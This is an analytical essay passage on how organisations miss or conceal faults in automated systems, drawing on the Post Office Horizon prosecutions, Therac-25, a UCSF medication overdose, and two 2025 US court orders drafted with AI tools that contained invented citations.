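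Courts rarely tested Horizon because defendants often pleaded guilty. In the 2007 civil case *Post Office v Castleton*, the judge concluded that the system had been working properly. Castleton had no lawyer and no access to Fujitsu's error records. The judge ordered him to pay nearly £26,000, and the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 made him bankrupt.

People also confused two questions, whether Horizon was usually right and whether a large shortfall usually meant theft. Suppose each year the software creates a large false shortfall at one in 200 branches, and one in 500 sub-postmasters steals a similar amount. In a year, 10,000 branches would have 50 false shortfalls and 20 thefts. Horizon would be right about more than 99% of branches, but 50 of the 70 shortfalls (71%) would be false.

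The number of convictions was a warning. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the preceding 11 years, an increase from about eight a year to more than 50. A magistrate who saw one case would not have known this, but the Post Office's lawyers could have counted the convictions. Someone who trusted Horizon could still have believed that it was catching thieves whom the old accounts had missed, and every guilty plea would have seemed to prove it.

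### The presumption that computers work

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on computer evidence in an English criminal case had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly and that any faults had not affected its output. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a reproduction of House of Lords debates, records that Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which proposes law reforms. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

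The presumption affects who has to prove what, in this order:

1. The prosecution produces a Horizon printout, and the court presumes that it is accurate.
2. The defendant has to produce some evidence that the software may have gone wrong.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the prosecution has to prove that the software was working.

The Expert Witness Institute describes the final shift in the burden of proof. Most sub-postmasters never reached that stage, because Fujitsu and the Post Office controlled the evidence they needed. Fujitsu kept the log of known errors, and only the Post Office could request the detailed transaction data behind a branch's accounts. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) says that judges often refuse to order the disclosure of material about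 computer evidence.

Seema Misra, who was tried in 2010, had a lawyer and an expert, unlike Castleton. Her defence repeatedly asked for records that might reveal faults. When the defence did not receive everything it wanted, judges refused to stop the case. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution, the jury convicted Misra, and she went to prison while pregnant.

A group of more than 500 sub-postmasters eventually obtained the error log by suing the Post Office, which had at first resisted handing it over. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found from the log and other evidence that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust and that bugs had caused shortfalls in branches.

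It is unclear how much the presumption itself contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on a journalist's website, says that to its author's knowledge nobody quoted the rule in a sub-postmaster's case. The Court of Appeal blamed the Post Office's conduct, finding that it had treated a shortfall as a definite loss and left the accused to prove otherwise. The presumption probably mattered as a background assumption, because a defence lawyer who knew the rule had less reason to spend a poor client's money on an expert.

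Restoring section 69 might not have prevented the scandal either. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords decided that a store detective could vouch for a shop's computerised tills, although she had no technical knowledge of them. The Post Office could have satisfied such a rule by having a confident employee testify, and signing statements of reliability could have become routine.

By October 2026 reform had made little progress. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Sarah Sackman, a justice minister, told Computer Weekly that a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence could devastate people's lives. In September 2026 the ministry's web page still classed it as a closed call for evidence, the label the government uses before it publishes an outcome. By then, the government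 that issued the call had left office.

Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law sooner. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, but withdrew the amendment. In March she proposed letting courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if they were satisfied it was reliable. She withdrew this amendment too, after the minister, Baroness Levitt, discussed the problem with its supporters. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House he expected the minister to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases.

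The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee made its next set of changes in June, in *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), and most of them took effect on 5 October. The changes skip from Part 18 of the rules to Part 24, so they do not amend the parts on expert evidence and hearsay, where a new test for computer evidence would fit most naturally.

Arbuthnot also described a letter in which the minister compared the rules in other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India requires authentication under a statute. Arbuthnot argued that criminal courts in those countries had kept working. In the debate, published at Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron, another supporter of the amendment, raised the harder problem of how defendants can show a fault in a system they cannot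 examine. A stricter test of reliability would not solve this problem unless courts also ordered disclosure of error logs.

### Not noticing and concealing

Only some of the people involved in the Horizon case fit the definition of shared blindness. Most judges and defence lawyers do not, because they lacked the records that would have revealed the fault. Fujitsu's engineers also fall outside the definition, because they recorded the bugs themselves.

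The Post Office's managers and lawyers fell between these groups. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, wrote that a number of its employees "knew or, at the very least should have known" that the early version of Horizon was capable of error. His wording covers both employees who failed to notice this and employees who let prosecutions continue on evidence they had reason to doubt.

Documents from the time show when some of them learned of faults and what they did next:

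- In 2010, Fujitsu and Post Office staff met about a bug that had affected about 40 branches. Their notes warned that news of it could affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data.
- In August 2010, a Post Office manager wrote an internal report defending Horizon. It argued against an independent review, partly because courts would learn that the Post Office doubted its own system.
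- In July 2013, a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that the Fujitsu engineer who had testified against Misra had failed to mention bugs he knew about. Misra did not learn of this advice until after 2019.
- In August 2013, Clarke warned the Post Office about an instruction to shred the minutes of meetings on Horizon's faults.

The 2010 report is the most useful of these for distinguishing a failure to notice problems from concealment. Its author may have sincerely believed in Horizon, but an organisation that declines to investigate because others might learn the result is doing more than failing to notice. The 2013 advice is even clearer, because after receiving it the Post Office could no longer claim that it had not been told about the engineer's evidence.

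The inquiry has left individual blame to a later volume, which Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* said would appear in September 2026 at the earliest, and probably later. The engineer told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained the duties of an expert witness to him, which, if true, would be a failure of divided responsibility rather than a lie. According to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*, Paula Vennells, a former chief executive, told the inquiry that she had been "too trusting". Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028.

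Eight months after the overdose at Hamilton, AECL representatives told the Tyler clinic that they knew of no overdoses. They may have misled the clinic, or they may not have known what their colleagues knew. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that information about the company is incomplete because nobody officially investigated the accidents.

Training and independent second checks can help people who have not noticed a fault, but they do nothing about people who have noticed it and keep quiet. Only outsiders with a right to see the records can expose them.

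### Two court orders drafted with AI

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders that contained invented or mistaken material. One of them, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey, refused on 30 June to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. About three weeks later, a defence lawyer told him that his opinion misstated the outcomes of three cases and contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, but lawyers in another shareholder case had already cited it to their own judge.

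On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in education. The state's lawyers pointed out that his order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and relied on statements not in the court's record. He replaced the order but at first declined to explain the errors in detail.

Both judges gave an account in October 2025, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for one. Neals wrote in his letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone, against the rules of his chambers and the law school. Wingate wrote in his that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from information in the court file.

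According to the letters, the drafts were published before anyone had carried out the usual reviews. In Wingate's chambers, a draft normally went through several levels of review, including citation checks, and he called the publication of this one a lapse in human oversight. Neals described a similar human error. The letters are less informative about how an unreviewed draft could go out under a judge's name. This is the more worrying part, because lawyers take a judge's name on an order to mean that the judge has read it.

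Anyone could have found the errors in minutes by looking up one of the citations, as opposing lawyers did. They had copies of the orders and access to the same legal databases, and they had a reason to check because their clients had just lost.

The judges have since changed their procedures. Neals put in writing the ban on AI that he had given his staff verbally. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and his staff must attach printed copies of the cases it cites. In interim guidance issued in July 2025, the office that administers the federal courts had allowed judges and their staff to use AI, but told them to verify its output and warned them against delegating decisions to it.

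More reviewers will not help much if a draft can still skip them. Suppose three successive checks each miss 10% of faulty drafts independently, and one draft in 200 goes out before any check. The share of faulty drafts that reach the public is

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

A fourth independent check would reduce this only to about 0.51%, because nearly all the remaining failures are drafts that nobody reviewed. Wingate's printed cases may therefore help more than his second clerk. It is easy to see when the printouts are missing, so a draft without them should be hard to publish by accident. A filing system that blocked any order without a recorded review would be even safer.

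### Assumptions, responsibility and routine

The four cases share three ingredients, but in different proportions.

| Case | Shared assumption | Who relied on whom | What routine had taught people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | The software could not be at fault | Clinics relied on AECL | Pauses do no harm |
| UCSF | An order that had passed earlier checks was safe | The nurse relied on the doctor, the pharmacist and the barcode | Alerts rarely matter |
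| Horizon | A shortfall meant missing money | Courts relied on the Post Office, which relied on Fujitsu | Accused sub-postmasters usually plead guilty |
| Court orders | A finished-looking draft had real sources | Each judge relied on staff, and staff relied on later review | Someone checks citations before publication |

Routine explains the most at UCSF, where closing an alert was almost always right. The Therac-25 operators had learned a similar habit, but habit cannot explain why the accidents continued after staff reported them. The separation between clinics explains that better, and it closely matches Turner's account, in which no single person has all the facts. Vaughan's model, in which people examine a warning and accept it, fits AECL's confident repairs better than it fits the doctor and pharmacist at UCSF, who barely looked at their alerts.

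Shared assumptions did the most damage in the Horizon cases, because they led each person to rely on the previous person's finding. Investigators treated the losses that auditors reported as theft, and the resulting guilty pleas were then taken as evidence that Horizon was reliable. The sub-postmasters were also an extreme example of a moral crumple zone, as they took the blame for software they had not chosen and could not inspect.

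The time it took to find each fault varied widely. Lawyers exposed the errors in the two court orders within weeks. Hager identified a cause of the Therac-25 overdoses about ten months after the first overdose. It took 20 years to establish Horizon's faults in court. The sub-postmasters had at least as strong a motive as the lawyers, and many were certain that the computer was wrong, but they could not see its records. Hager could test his machine and had the authority to take it out of service. At UCSF, nobody who had doubts pursued them, and the mistake came to light when the patient had a seizure. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but a strong motive to find the fault seems to have helped little without access to the system or its records.

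### The failures that leave a record

These cases are not a random sample, because the cases that become public come disproportionately from organisations that chose to disclose them or faced an opponent who could force them to. In *The downsides of automating health care*, Skeptical Scalpel (2015) praises UCSF for allowing Wachter to publish its overdose case, and the patient, his mother and the staff for telling their stories. Other hospitals may have had similar overdoses and kept them private. Leveson and Turner observe that fear of lawsuits and lost business makes the details of serious engineering mistakes hard to obtain.

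Successful checks rarely produce a report. A clerk who finds an invented case deletes it, and a pharmacist who spots a wrong unit calls the doctor. Suppose two pharmacies each let through one disastrous order in a year, but the first caught 400 others (99.8% of all such orders) and the second caught four (80%). Inquiries into the two disasters would both describe a missed alert and a busy pharmacist, and could easily recommend the same changes.

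Hindsight also obscures how much work it would have taken to prevent the overdose by reading every alert. If half of UCSF's 350,000 monthly orders produce an alert, pharmacists see about 175,000 alerts a month. Reading each one for ten seconds would take 486 hours, roughly the monthly working time of three full-time pharmacists. If one alert a year concerned an overdose like Garcia's, they would have to read about 2.1 million alerts to find it, and might stop paying attention long before they did. Fewer alerts, or a limit that blocks a 39-fold dose, would be a more realistic remedy than telling pharmacists to be careful.

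Knowing the outcome also affects what people remember. The World's *When technology goes wrong* (2016) reports that Wachter asked Levitt what she had been thinking. She said she had thought what a good kid Garcia was to take all the tablets, and then began to cry. The tablets looked absurd to her afterwards, but her first answer is a better guide to how they looked that night. The judges' letters deserve more caution, because the people responsible for the orders wrote them months later and under political pressure. As in Vaughan's study of NASA, documents that people wrote before they knew the outcome are safer evidence. Horizon left thousands of these, which is why its history can be dated precisely and why the sub-postmasters needed to see them at trial.
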